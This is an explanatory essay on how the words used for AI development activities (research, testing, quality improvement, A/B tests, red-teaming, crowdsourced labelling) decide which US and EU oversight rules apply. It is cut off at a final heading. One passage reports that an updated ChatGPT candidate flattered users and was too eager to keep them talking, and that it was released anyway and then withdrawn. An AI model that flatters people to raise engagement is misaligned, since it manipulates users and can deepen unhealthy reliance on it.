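# How the words used for AI development activities decide which oversight rules apply

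## How a rule attaches to an activity

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them on data, adjust them, measure what they can do, try to break them and compare versions on users. Three bodies of law each govern part of this work. Research-ethics rules protect people whom researchers study, data-protection rules govern the use of information about people, and product-safety rules govern what a company may sell or put to use. A rule's trigger is the fact or purpose that makes it apply to an activity. A label is the word an organisation uses for what it is doing, such as "research", "testing" or "preview". Statutes and product teams often use the same words to mean different things.

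Two companies can do the same thing to their users but have different duties to them because they describe the activity differently. Suppose each company gives half of a group of users a plain chatbot and the other half a more affectionate one, then compares the halves. One company calls this a study of loneliness, and the other calls it a product test. The study may need informed consent and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people under US federal rules, while the product test may need neither.

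OpenAI came close to doing both within about half a year. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab in the autumn of 2024. The researchers asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to the ordinary text version, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive and emotionally responsive. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. An IRB approved the trial. According to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants gave explicit consent and received $100.

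In April 2025 OpenAI tried out candidate updates to ChatGPT on some of its ordinary users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the checks before launch as automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a small test on users, with no mention of review by an ethics committee or a request for consent.

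The trial's organisers recruited paid volunteers, set them a daily task and gave them questionnaires, while in April OpenAI studied existing users through feedback buttons, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Both times, though, the company gave different people different versions of a chatbot and measured how they responded.

In medicine, formal ethical scrutiny has traditionally depended on whether a project counts as research or practice, although hospitals' quality-improvement projects increasingly use the same rigorous methods as research, as *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* explains. This distinction doesn't match the level of risk either. According to *Learning health care systems*, patients who face risks in a quality-improvement study lack the protections that research subjects have, while much work labeled research is no riskier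 than ordinary care and still gets strict review. Technology companies often have no ethics committee at all. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described a lack of formal ethics review in industry and non-profits as an obstacle to work with human subjects. A company can hire an outside board, as OpenAI and MIT did, but it first has to decide that it needs one.

### What the five activities involve

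Developers train a model by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Much of the training material comes from the internet, and some comes from users. A study of privacy policies described by Stanford University (2025) found that six leading US companies feed users' chats back into their models, some with an opt-out and some without. Staff or contractors may also read the chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) compares the terms on which five chatbot services reuse conversations for training and let human annotators review them.

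Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data and for a narrower aim. Developers can give the model ideal answers to imitate, or they can have it write answers, score them and adjust its weights to favour the answers that scored well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. Fine-tuning can still have a large effect on users. HH came out of a new round of this training on top of an existing base model.

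Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or how it behaves. Often the evaluator runs a fixed set of questions through the model and scores the output, with no member of the public involved. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that such tests miss harms that build up over repeated conversations, such as unhealthy attachment or overreliance. They propose evaluating the interaction between model and person, which brings people into an activity that could previously be done without them.

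In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. They may be employees, outside experts or contractors, and the work can affect them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that external red-teamers with early access to ChatGPT's advanced voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

An A/B test is an experiment on a live product. The company randomly assigns users to a control group, which sees the existing version, or a treatment group, which sees the new one (*AgentA/B*, 2025). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the company can attribute a difference in behaviour to the new version. Clinical trials use random assignment for the same reason.

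In practice the five activities overlap. Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until a model meets their specification. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to judge versions in A/B tests, and had also added such clicks to the scoring used to train the model. A user who clicks cannot tell whether the click will be used for testing, training, or both.

### Four kinds of trigger

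Some rules depend on an activity's purpose. The Common Rule, the US federal policy protecting human research subjects, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. An activity counts as research only if it is designed to produce generalizable knowledge, meaning findings that hold beyond the setting studied. If two companies ran identical code on identical users, but only one set out to learn something general, only that company would be doing research in this sense.

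Other rules depend on whether the activity involves a person or information about one. In addition to its purpose test, the Common Rule applies only if there is a human subject. According to UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, this is someone from whom the investigator obtains information by interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. One project can include some activities that meet this condition and others that don't. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a research institute's ethics committee classed the sessions with user testers as exempt from IRB oversight. It classed a heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers check a design against a list of principles, as not human-subjects research.

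The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, roughly any information about an identifiable person, whether or not the purpose is research. A chatbot company meets that condition almost constantly. Many technology products collect and analyse user data as part of their normal operation, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Research-ethics and data-protection duties can also arise together. An internal UK government committee reviewed both for *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI.

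In product law, an event usually triggers the rules. Most duties under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, begin when a company places a system on the market (first supplies it in the EU) or puts it into service (supplies it for first use, including its own). Under Recital 25 of the 2024 text, the Act does not apply to product-oriented research, testing and development before that point, though its provisions on testing in real-world conditions still apply. US state laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, also rely heavily on an event. California's SB 53, the first of these laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The largest developers must also assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

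Event triggers work best when there is a recognisable moment of release. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor describes software as a "continual beta", in which companies observe users in real time instead of issuing discrete versions as they once did. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of a single ChatGPT model in about a year. The engineering does not settle which of these updates, if any, legally counted as a new release.

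A rule can also apply because someone has changed a system enough for it to count as new, or enough to bring it under a rule that didn't cover it before. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but fine-tuning that adds 2 × 10^24 puts it above. Computing power is a poor guide to what users will notice, though, since a small adjustment that makes a chatbot far more affectionate may add almost nothing to the total. The EU AI Act has its own tests for modified systems.

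### When the word itself matters

Sometimes a statute defines the word, and that definition overrides the organisation's own usage. MICA, an art college in Baltimore, uses "research" very broadly for its own purposes but refers staff who work with human subjects to the federal definition. Under that definition, an activity can be research even if it belongs to a programme that does not count as research for other purposes. Definitions also vary between statutes. Marshall University compares the health department's definition, which is based on generalizable knowledge, with the Food and Drug Administration's, which is based on an experiment involving a "test article" (broadly, a product that the agency regulates) and one or more people.

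In other cases the word is only evidence of the activity's purpose. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), non-binding advice to the health department from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, considers the argument that collecting data solely to train or validate an algorithm is not research. It accepts the argument when the makers will use the algorithm only on the original dataset, and rejects it when they intend a tool for a broader community or for data not yet collected. On this view, the word "validation" is evidence of what the developers intend, as a memo or a list of hypotheses would be, and stronger evidence can outweigh it. For example, OpenAI and MIT registered their research questions in advance, which suggests an aim beyond one product, while an A/B test before a launch suggests a business decision. Classification is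 difficult when a company has both aims.

In other cases, the word used for an activity has no legal effect. OpenAI calls its staff's hands-on trials "vibe checks", but the phrase doesn't change which rules apply to them. A user's chat that relates to an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, even if the company files it under "telemetry".

The same word can affect whether one law applies but not another, or have opposite effects under different laws. The Common Rule's definition of research includes testing as a possible part of a systematic investigation. Under Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, testing before release is a reason the Act does not yet apply. A developer who calls an activity "testing" to avoid the AI Act may therefore be using a term from the Common Rule's definition of research. The word does not affect whether someone is processing personal data, which is the GDPR's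 basic question.

### The example case

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot with users in the United States and the European Union. It trains its model on their chats, then fine-tunes a warmer version. There is real demand for warmer models. When OpenAI announced that it would retire an older, more agreeable model, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among users who found the replacement cold. The company pays contractors to provoke bad answers from the warmer version. Finally, it gives the old and new versions to 100,000 users each for two weeks and compares how often people return and how many show signs of distress.

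Both measurements have counterparts in the industry. OpenAI pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It has also looked for distress in a sample of conversations, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. At those rates, each group in the example would contain about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150 with potentially heightened attachment. Numbers that small vary by chance. With 70 cases expected in each group, a conventional statistical test (at the 5% level) would detect a difference only if the gap were roughly 23 cases or more, and groups of a few thousand would reveal only an enormous effect. A company that wants to know whether warmth harms people therefore has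 a reason to expose a large number of people to it.

The company could call the two-week comparison an A/B test, a safety evaluation, a research study or a preview without altering a line of code. Several questions follow:

- Is the comparison research if the company keeps the results to itself, and does it become research if an employee later publishes them?
- Are the contractors only workers, or also human subjects if the company records how the job affects them?
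- May the company use a chat that someone wrote to get advice on a divorce to train the warmer version, and is "improving the service" a sufficient description of that use?
- Does looking for signs of distress call for a stronger justification than counting return visits?
- Is the warmer version a new product or the old one with a different manner?
- If it is new, does its release happen when the first of the 100,000 users sees it, or only when everyone does?

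## "Research" and "quality improvement" in US human-subjects law

Whether the example company's two-week comparison is research under the Common Rule depends on a definition that federal agencies kept word for word when they revised the rule in 2017. In the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version of the rule, *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An activity that fits this definition creates duties only if the rule binds the organisation, the activity has human subjects and no exemption applies.

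### The definition, phrase by phrase

The regulation doesn't define "systematic investigation," and the phrase excludes very little AI development. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a training session at the University of California San Diego, Pratt (2025) treats even building a chatbot only to learn French as probably systematic. An A/B test certainly is, because it uses random assignment and measures chosen beforehand. A developer who tries a few prompts and moves on may not be investigating anything systematically.

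The next phrase includes testing and evaluation, so a company cannot take a study outside the definition by calling it a test or an evaluation. But a test is research only if it is also designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Checking whether an update crashes on older phones is systematic testing, but it is not meant to produce such knowledge.

Whether an activity counts as research depends mostly on the phrase "designed to," which refers to the plan rather than the outcome. A study that finds nothing is still research if its designers were seeking general knowledge, and a routine check doesn't become research because it turns up something surprising. The word "contribute" also makes the definition broad, since general knowledge doesn't have to be the main aim.

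"Generalizable knowledge" is the hardest phrase to apply. The regulation does not define it either, and universities have written their own definitions. Millersville University's definition covers information that should expand the knowledge base of a scholarly field and that either applies to people beyond those studied or serves to build theories or inform policy. Pratt says a chatbot that helps anyone learn French is generalizable because it applies to a broad population, while one that teaches French only to its maker probably is not.

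Pratt's example focuses on who will use the product rather than what the developers learn. Taken literally, it would make nearly all commercial AI development research, since companies build chatbots for anyone who wants one. Bowdoin College instead treats a project to assess or improve one organisation's services as outside the definition of research, even if the project resembles research in many ways. On that approach, a company that studies its own chatbot is learning about its own service, however many millions of people use it. The regulation's text supports either reading. It seems more useful to look at whether the team is seeking knowledge about its product, such as whether version B keeps users longer than version A, or about people, such as whether warm chatbots make lonely people lonelier.

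HHS's definition also lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research:

- scholarly and journalistic work, such as biography, oral history and legal research, that focuses directly on the specific individuals whose information it uses
- public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, requests, requires or authorises
- collection and analysis of information by or for a criminal justice agency, under law or court order and solely for criminal justice purposes
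- authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions.

Neither product testing nor quality improvement is on the list. Federal agencies proposed excluding certain quality-improvement work in 2015 but dropped the idea. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), published in the Federal Register, explains that the exclusion could create more confusion than it resolved and could obstruct improvement work that was never meant to fall under the rule. A company that tests its product therefore has to argue that the test doesn't meet the definition of research.

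The surveillance item also covers tracking injuries from consumer products, which makes it relevant to chatbots. If a health authority asked a chatbot company to monitor users for signs of psychosis, the monitoring might not count as "research". If the company started the same monitoring on its own initiative, whether it counted as research would depend on the purpose of the monitoring.

### Whom the rule binds

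HHS's guidance on quality improvement addresses four questions in a fixed order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, and whether a federal agency conducts or supports it. For a private company, it makes sense to start with the last question, because the answer usually determines whether the Common Rule applies. The agencies that issued the rule acknowledged in 2017 that they have no statutory authority to apply it directly to all US human-subjects research.

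In 2015, federal agencies proposed extending the Common Rule to clinical trials, whoever paid for them, at US institutions that already received federal support for other research on people. The proposal drew about 70 comments, and a slim majority opposed it. Critics warned that it would cover low-risk social research and randomised quality-improvement projects. Some pointed out that it would not cover organisations with no federal funding, and that only Congress could deal with those. The agencies withdrew the proposal. Even if they had adopted it, an AI company without federal research money would have stayed outside the rule.

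Institutions that do federally supported research on people file an assurance, a written promise to comply with the rule, unless all of that research is exempt. Until HHS changed the assurance in March 2026, US institutions could choose to tick a box on the form to extend the promise to all their non-exempt research on people, whatever its funding. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rule, could then oversee the privately funded work as well. OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029* now covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports.

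An institution can still apply the Common Rule to all its research as internal policy, but according to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, OHRP will not oversee research covered only by such a policy. An AI company that announces it follows the Common Rule is now describing its own policy, and OHRP will not check whether the company follows it.

A company can also acquire duties under state law or by taking part in someone else's federally supported study. A research institution told the agencies that Virginia, for example, applies its own human-subjects regulations where the federal ones do not apply. For federally supported studies, HHS generally considers an institution engaged in research when its employees obtain data about living people by interacting or intervening with them for research purposes. If the chatbot company's engineers ran the comparison as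 part of a federally funded university project, the company would probably need its own assurance. The university might insist on review even without federal money, since commenters told the agencies that almost all institutions already require it regardless of funding.

### Exemptions, and who decides on them

Suppose the rule binds the company and the activity is research with human subjects. Many such studies are nevertheless exempt. Others can have expedited review, in which the IRB's chair or another designated member decides, if they fit a listed category and pose minimal risk. That means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The full board reviews the rest. Pratt sorts a range of AI projects in this way:

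| Project | Result under the Common Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training an algorithm to detect bias on a de-identified dataset | No human subjects | No contact with people and no identifiable private information |
| Interviewing adults to train an AI to speak like a human | Exempt | Interviews |
| Asking adults to guess which of two partners is human and which is an AI | Exempt | Benign behavioural intervention |
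| Collecting oral histories to train an AI in storytelling | Expedited review | Listed category for interviews and oral history |
| Assigning academic counselling to students by AI and tracking their success | Full board | No exempt or expedited category fits |

Oral history appears both in this table and in HHS's list of activities that are not research. Recording an interview with a retired miner is not research when a historian does it to portray the miner's life, but it becomes research when a developer does it to train a model, because the developer wants patterns that hold for storytellers in general.

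The Common Rule does not specify how an institution must decide that a study is exempt. In 2015 the agencies proposed mandatory procedures and an official decision tool, but adopted neither. Some institutions may therefore leave the decision to the IRB office and others to the researchers, a freedom that worried many commenters on the proposals. For federally supported work, the head of the funding agency makes the final decision on whether the rule covers an activity, and must follow the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. A company outside the rule has no such official above it, so its own managers or lawyers, who have an interest in the answer, decide what counts as research.

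### SACHRP's advice on AI

The version of SACHRP's advice that HHS posted with an approval date of July 2022 does not say that validating an algorithm for wider use is research. The committee added that view by October. It reasoned by analogy with in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. The makers of a blood test need research participants because they have to develop the test on samples from some people before anyone can use it on others. Developers who train an algorithm on some people's data for use on others are in the same position, so SACHRP wants the same degree of oversight for them.

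The analogy works best for an algorithm that predicts illness, because the link it finds between a scan and a disease is a general fact about bodies. It is weaker when a company adjusts a chatbot's tone, because the resulting model works for new users but the company may not have learned anything it could write down. Still, SACHRP's advice concerns tools meant for a broader community, and a consumer chatbot is such a tool.

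Classifying AI development as "research" would bring less protection than one might expect. AI developers often use data collected for another purpose, and SACHRP notes that such reuse is often exempt. Where it is not, the committee expected IRBs to find minimal risk, use expedited review and waive consent, because researchers could not practicably ask everyone in a large dataset. It also expected most IRBs to disregard harms to groups, such as profiling or entrenched bias, because under the rule they should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. SACHRP called much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. For someone whose old chats go into a training set, the classification might mean only that one more person reviews the paperwork. It matters more when a company does something to people, as in an experiment, because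 the exemption for reused data does not cover that.

SACHRP asked HHS to reconsider what makes data identifiable, define private and public information in a way that suits the internet, and find ways to hear from groups that AI research may affect. The Common Rule already requires the agencies to re-examine identifiability at least every four years, and SACHRP said in 2022 that this review was overdue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) still treats identifiability as an open issue, along with whether the rule adequately protects people whose information researchers reuse to develop AI.

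### Quality improvement

HHS's guidance on quality improvement is non-binding and predates the current rule, but the department says it still reflects its thinking. HHS considers most quality improvement work not to be research. One example in the guidance is a group of hospitals that introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether errors have fallen as expected. Another is a clinic that adopts a widely accepted test of older patients' mental capacity and audits whether staff are using it.

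In both examples, the staff already have good reason to think the practice works and want to know whether it is working at their own facility. The guidance contrasts this with a project that introduces an untested clinical intervention, partly to improve care and partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works. Such a project may be both quality improvement and research, and calling it quality improvement does not remove the need for IRB review.

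For chatbots, this would separate two kinds of A/B test that product teams usually treat alike. A company that fixes a known fault and confirms that complaints have dropped resembles the hospitals with their prescription errors. A company that tries a new personality on 100,000 people without knowing how it will affect them is closer to testing a new treatment. Novelty alone does not make the test research, since the company may want the evidence only to decide about the launch. But the less a company knows about a change beforehand, the harder it is to describe the test as routine checking.

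The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, counts quality assessment and improvement as "health care operations", provided that generalizable knowledge is not the "primary purpose" of any resulting studies. A hospital may use patients' records for its operations without their authorisation, but for research it generally needs their authorisation or a waiver from an IRB or a privacy board. The Common Rule's definition of research does not contain the word "primary", so a hospital project whose secondary aim is generalizable knowledge can be operations under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule.

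This overlap can leave patients with less protection than either rule seems to provide. To avoid double regulation, the Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information when the HIPAA privacy rule already governs that use, including use for health care operations. A hospital that reuses old records mainly to improve a chatbot, and secondarily for a wider scientific aim, might need neither the patients' permission nor an IRB's approval. HIPAA binds health plans, most health-care providers and their contractors, so it would normally apply to the example company only if a hospital or insurer offered the chatbot to patients.

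### The FDA's separate test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates experiments with a test article, which it calls clinical investigations, regardless of who funds them or whether they aim to produce general knowledge. A company that tests an unapproved medical device on people solely to bring it to market is conducting a clinical investigation, even if it learns nothing useful to anyone else.

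The FDA's definition of a subject is also wider in one respect, because in a device study it includes a person on whose specimen the investigators use the device. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) extends this to data in *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, whose title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. NIH tells its researchers that FDA rules do not distinguish identifiable from de-identified data. It says that a team training a model on human data to detect who may develop a disease needs IRB review, even at the training stage and even if nobody in the dataset can be identified. Under the Common Rule, the same de-identified dataset would have no human subjects.

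Pratt describes a narrower practice in San Diego, where the university usually doesn't regard its own part as FDA-regulated if it only shares data with an outside developer that houses the model elsewhere. This is compatible with NIH's position, which addresses people who build the model rather than institutions that supply the data. Where FDA rules do apply, they are stricter than the Common Rule. Pratt notes that they have no equivalent of its exempt categories and always require annual continuing review. In September 2022 the FDA proposed to harmonise its rules with the Common Rule, but it has not finalised the change.

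For a chatbot company, whether the FDA's rules apply depends almost entirely on whether the product is a medical device. Software can be one if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Apps for stress reduction or relaxation are not devices if their makers don't claim they do any of these things. How the company describes its product therefore matters more under the FDA's rules than under the Common Rule. A trial of the warmer version's effects is probably outside the FDA's rules if the company advertises that version as a pleasant companion, but it may be a clinical investigation that needs an IRB if the company advertises it as a treatment for depression.

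### Intention to publish

In practice, many institutions look for a simpler sign of research than purpose, usually a plan to publish. In Allen College's chart, researchers are presumed to intend publication from the outset, while people doing quality improvement may not be. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1* also lists publication among the differences between research and evaluation. Neither institution relies on publication alone, as both also mention filling a gap in scientific knowledge and testing the results of earlier studies.

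Intent to publish is a popular sign that a project is research because investigators can say yes or no before the project starts, whereas deciding whether the work is generalizable tends to require a longer explanation. Publication and generalizability also tend to go together, because journals prefer findings that matter to readers at other institutions.

HHS does not consider publication enough to make a project research. People publish accounts of work that isn't research because others may find them interesting, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. Millersville calls the belief that publication requires IRB review a "long-standing myth". HHS also allows organisations to collect and release performance figures for practical use without counting this as research. For example, they can release individual surgeons' infection rates to help patients choose a surgeon.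 By the same logic, a chatbot company could publish how often each of its models produces signs of distress, to help customers compare them, without this counting as research.

Using publication as the test for research is a more serious error in industry than in universities. Academics publish most of what they find, so the test would cover most of their research. Companies can run large, careful studies of human behaviour and keep the results as trade secrets. Under a publication test, those studies would not count as research, and a company that shared a worrying result would face more scrutiny than one that kept it secret.

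A test of purpose avoids that incentive and can also be defended on principle. The 2017 rule's preamble describes research subjects as people who may give their time and accept risk for the benefit of society. Patients in ordinary treatment also take risks, but for their own benefit. If the person in charge also wants to learn something for the benefit of others, they have a reason to act against the patient's interests, and outside review provides a check. The purpose also exists before the work begins, when a review can still change the work.

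The alternatives also have drawbacks. A trigger based on random assignment would cover trivial comparisons of button colours. The agencies considered limiting their extension to clinical trials with more than minimal risk, but concluded that somebody would then have to assess the risk of every project, including many harmless ones. The purpose test, however, depends on facts the organisation controls. A company can write a modest purpose into its planning document without changing the risk to the user who receives the warmer chatbot. An honest investigator can apply the test well, but it is poor at catching a dishonest one unless someone can inspect the protocol, the choice of measures and how the company later uses the results.

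### The comparison with and without a paper

As described so far, the example company has no federal support, so the Common Rule does not apply to its comparison. Planning a paper, or even publishing one in a leading journal, would not change that.

Suppose that a federal grant pays for the comparison. If the team only wants to decide which version to release, and plans no paper, the comparison is probably not research. If the team also wants to find out whether warmth causes distress, to guide the design of later models, there is a good case that the comparison is research, even though the findings will stay inside the company. The company could reply that later models are still its own service. That reply is weaker if the team has recorded a hypothesis about people in general, or measures things that are irrelevant to the launch.

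A plan to publish a paper supports classifying the comparison as research but does not settle the question. An article on how the company organised its test and rolled out the winning version could describe ordinary product work, but an article on how warm chatbots affect human loneliness would be strong evidence that the team designed the comparison to produce general knowledge.

If an employee thinks of the paper only after the comparison, the comparison keeps its original status because nobody designed it for that purpose. The new analysis is research, but it has no human subjects if the employee receives the logs without anything that readily identifies users. A company could therefore run a test as product improvement, strip the names and publish without IRB review at any stage. This is lawful if the scientific aim really came later, but if the team had that aim from the start, the comparison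 was research when it began.

If the federally funded comparison is research, it is unlikely to be exempt. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions covers only adults who agree in advance, and the company hasn't asked anyone. An IRB could waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm users' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. The dispute would probably be over whether the risk is minimal. That risk includes any extra cases of users showing signs of psychosis because of the warmer version, but not cases that would have occurred with either version. The company is running the comparison partly because it doesn't know how many extra cases there will be.

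Measuring distress could also turn a study into a clinical trial, which HHS defines as research that assigns people to interventions to evaluate effects on biomedical or behavioural health-related outcomes. Counting return visits would hardly qualify, but looking for signs of psychosis or mania might. A company could therefore be running a clinical trial only because it checked whether its product was hurting anyone.

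## Annotators, contractors and testers: workers or human subjects?

The Common Rule covers research only if it has human subjects, and many of the people who supply data to AI developers may not be subjects. Some label text or images, some rate a chatbot's answers, and others try to provoke it into giving bad ones. Many are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information, so the status of these people depends on whether the information obtained is about them.

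*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) argues that these words separate information about a worker from information that merely comes from one. A crowdworker is a human subject only if the researchers analyse information about that worker, though the study's wider question can concern something else. For example, researchers who test a treatment for high blood pressure want to learn about everyone with the condition, but they analyse readings about particular patients, so those patients are subjects.

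### Labelling, writing questions and provoking a chatbot

The most common job is labelling. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, crowdworkers marked the parts of speech in a text, and the researchers trained a model on the labels. The researchers interacted with the workers and used what they produced, but the labels described the text rather than the workers. The researchers may have held information about the workers to pay them, but they drew no general conclusions from it. On this analysis, the workers were not human subjects.

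As a contrasting case, two of the three authors cite their earlier randomised comparison of ways to write questions. One group of crowdworkers read passages and wrote five questions about each, for 15 cents a question. The other group read the same passages but had to write questions that a model would answer wrongly, and earned another 15 cents each time the model failed. The researchers then compared the questions to learn how each arrangement affected the workers' behaviour, so the workers clearly were human subjects, even though the team also used their questions to train models. A worker in the first group could not have told this job from ordinary data collection.

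Work that involves provoking a chatbot is harder to classify. In another study, crowdworkers tried to get unsafe replies from a chatbot so that the researchers could train safer models. The transcripts can be treated as information about the chatbot or about the workers, depending on what a researcher wants to know. The researchers also drew up a taxonomy of offensive language for classifying what the workers had written, and suggested that future research could use it. With the taxonomy and the transcripts, someone could work out which workers were inclined to particular kinds of abuse, or good at them.

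### The argument from symmetry

Kaushik and colleagues defend their view by arguing that a task should have the same classification whether a researcher or a crowdworker does it. The two groups often do the same task in different studies. For example, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while the researchers in an earlier study did the highlighting themselves. Either all of these people were human subjects or none of them were. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves, so the crowdworkers are better seen as extra members of the research team. Otherwise, everyone who passes useful information to a colleague would be a human subject, including the staff of an ordinary medical trial.

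One objection is that the law already treats people who do identical work differently, since employees have rights that contractors lack. The reply is that employment status changes what people are entitled to, but not whether the activity is work or research.

The argument is persuasive when any competent person could do the task, but it is weaker for much of the rating work behind chatbots. A company that wants to know which of two answers people find warmer can't just ask its engineers, because it wants the reactions of people unlike them. When it matters who does the task, the answers are partly information about the people who gave them.

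Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, make a similar point about a wider range of tasks. Classifying the emotion in a text may reveal a worker's mood, and identifying hate speech may reveal their political views. Even for a purely factual task, Mechanical Turk automatically gives researchers each worker's completion time and worker ID, a permanent code linked to the person's account. Shmueli and colleagues count these IDs as identifiable private information, so in their view obtaining them is enough to require an initial review.

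Kaushik and colleagues describe this as the view that all crowdworkers in machine learning are human subjects, but the 2021 paper is more cautious. It calls the workers' status a "gray area" in some cases and accepts that some tasks may need no IRB application even when workers are at risk. It also warns that a blanket rule could have a "chilling effect" on university researchers, who would have to seek approval while competitors in industry would not. The real disagreement is about how much a person's answers reveal about them and how cautious a researcher should be when this is unclear.

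IRBs also disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College's guidance, quoted by Kaushik and colleagues, suggests that questions about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition, as when an interviewer asks students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's guidance includes any project that involves interaction with participants and leads to publication. Under the University of Washington's guidance, quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, questions about what people think of something are usually about those people. A contractor who rates a chatbot's warmth would probably be a human subject at Washington but perhaps not at Whittier.

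New York University was more permissive than either paper would suggest. According to *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), the university's IRB confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers was exempt from its oversight, including experiments on how to collect the data. Such experiments closely resemble the comparison of question-writing methods that Kaushik and colleagues consider a clear case of human-subjects research. The researchers also held worker IDs, which they kept secure and did not release.

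### Two loopholes

The distinction between "about" and "from" depends on what researchers do with the information, so they can sometimes avoid review by dividing up the work. Kaushik and colleagues describe two ways to do this without changing what happens to the workers.

In the first case, one team pays crowdworkers to write thousands of questions and trains a model on them. It analyses only the questions, so it may not need IRB review. It then releases the dataset, replacing each worker's identity with an anonymous code. A second team downloads the data and studies the workers, using the codes to see which questions came from the same person. This team has never interacted with the workers and has no identifiable information about them, so it may not need review either. If one team had done both, it would have needed IRB review, including of how it treated the workers.

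This has happened with real datasets, apparently without intent to evade the rule. Several teams released question-answering and reasoning datasets with anonymous worker codes. In 2019 other researchers used such datasets to test whether models trained on one group of workers' writing also performed well on another group's. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a text.

The second loophole needs only one team, which collects information both from and about the workers under a protocol that proposes to analyse only the information from them. The team then anonymises everything and submits a second protocol to use the anonymised data to study the workers. Neither protocol seems to involve human subjects, although together they answer the same questions as a single study that would need approval. An alert IRB could reasonably treat the two as one project if it saw both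 and knew that the team had planned them together, but it might not see both or might not know about the plan.

Kaushik and colleagues would close the first loophole by adding "or releases" to the definition, so that it covers a researcher who obtains information through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. Anyone planning to publish a dataset that others could use to study the workers would need approval before collecting it, even if they intended to anonymise it. Later users would need approval only if they tried to identify people.

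This would put the review at the only stage when someone can still change how the researchers treat the workers. But it could also subject many harmless datasets to review. If a model can learn to recognise a worker's writing, almost any collection of text that keeps worker codes could support research about the workers. IRBs would have to judge research questions that nobody has yet asked. Some teams would probably remove the codes to avoid the paperwork, making it harder for other researchers to check whether a few prolific workers had skewed the data.

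Adding "releases" would not affect a team that never releases its data, so the authors also propose that IRBs review a portfolio of related studies together. They borrow the idea from drug development, where a portfolio is a series of trials with common objectives. Researchers would have to say in advance what data they will collect and every question they might use it to answer. Because questions in machine learning often arise only after the data exists, the authors expect researchers to return to the IRB as their plans change, which takes time for both the researchers and the IRB. Neither change would apply to a company outside the Common Rule.

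### What AI papers report

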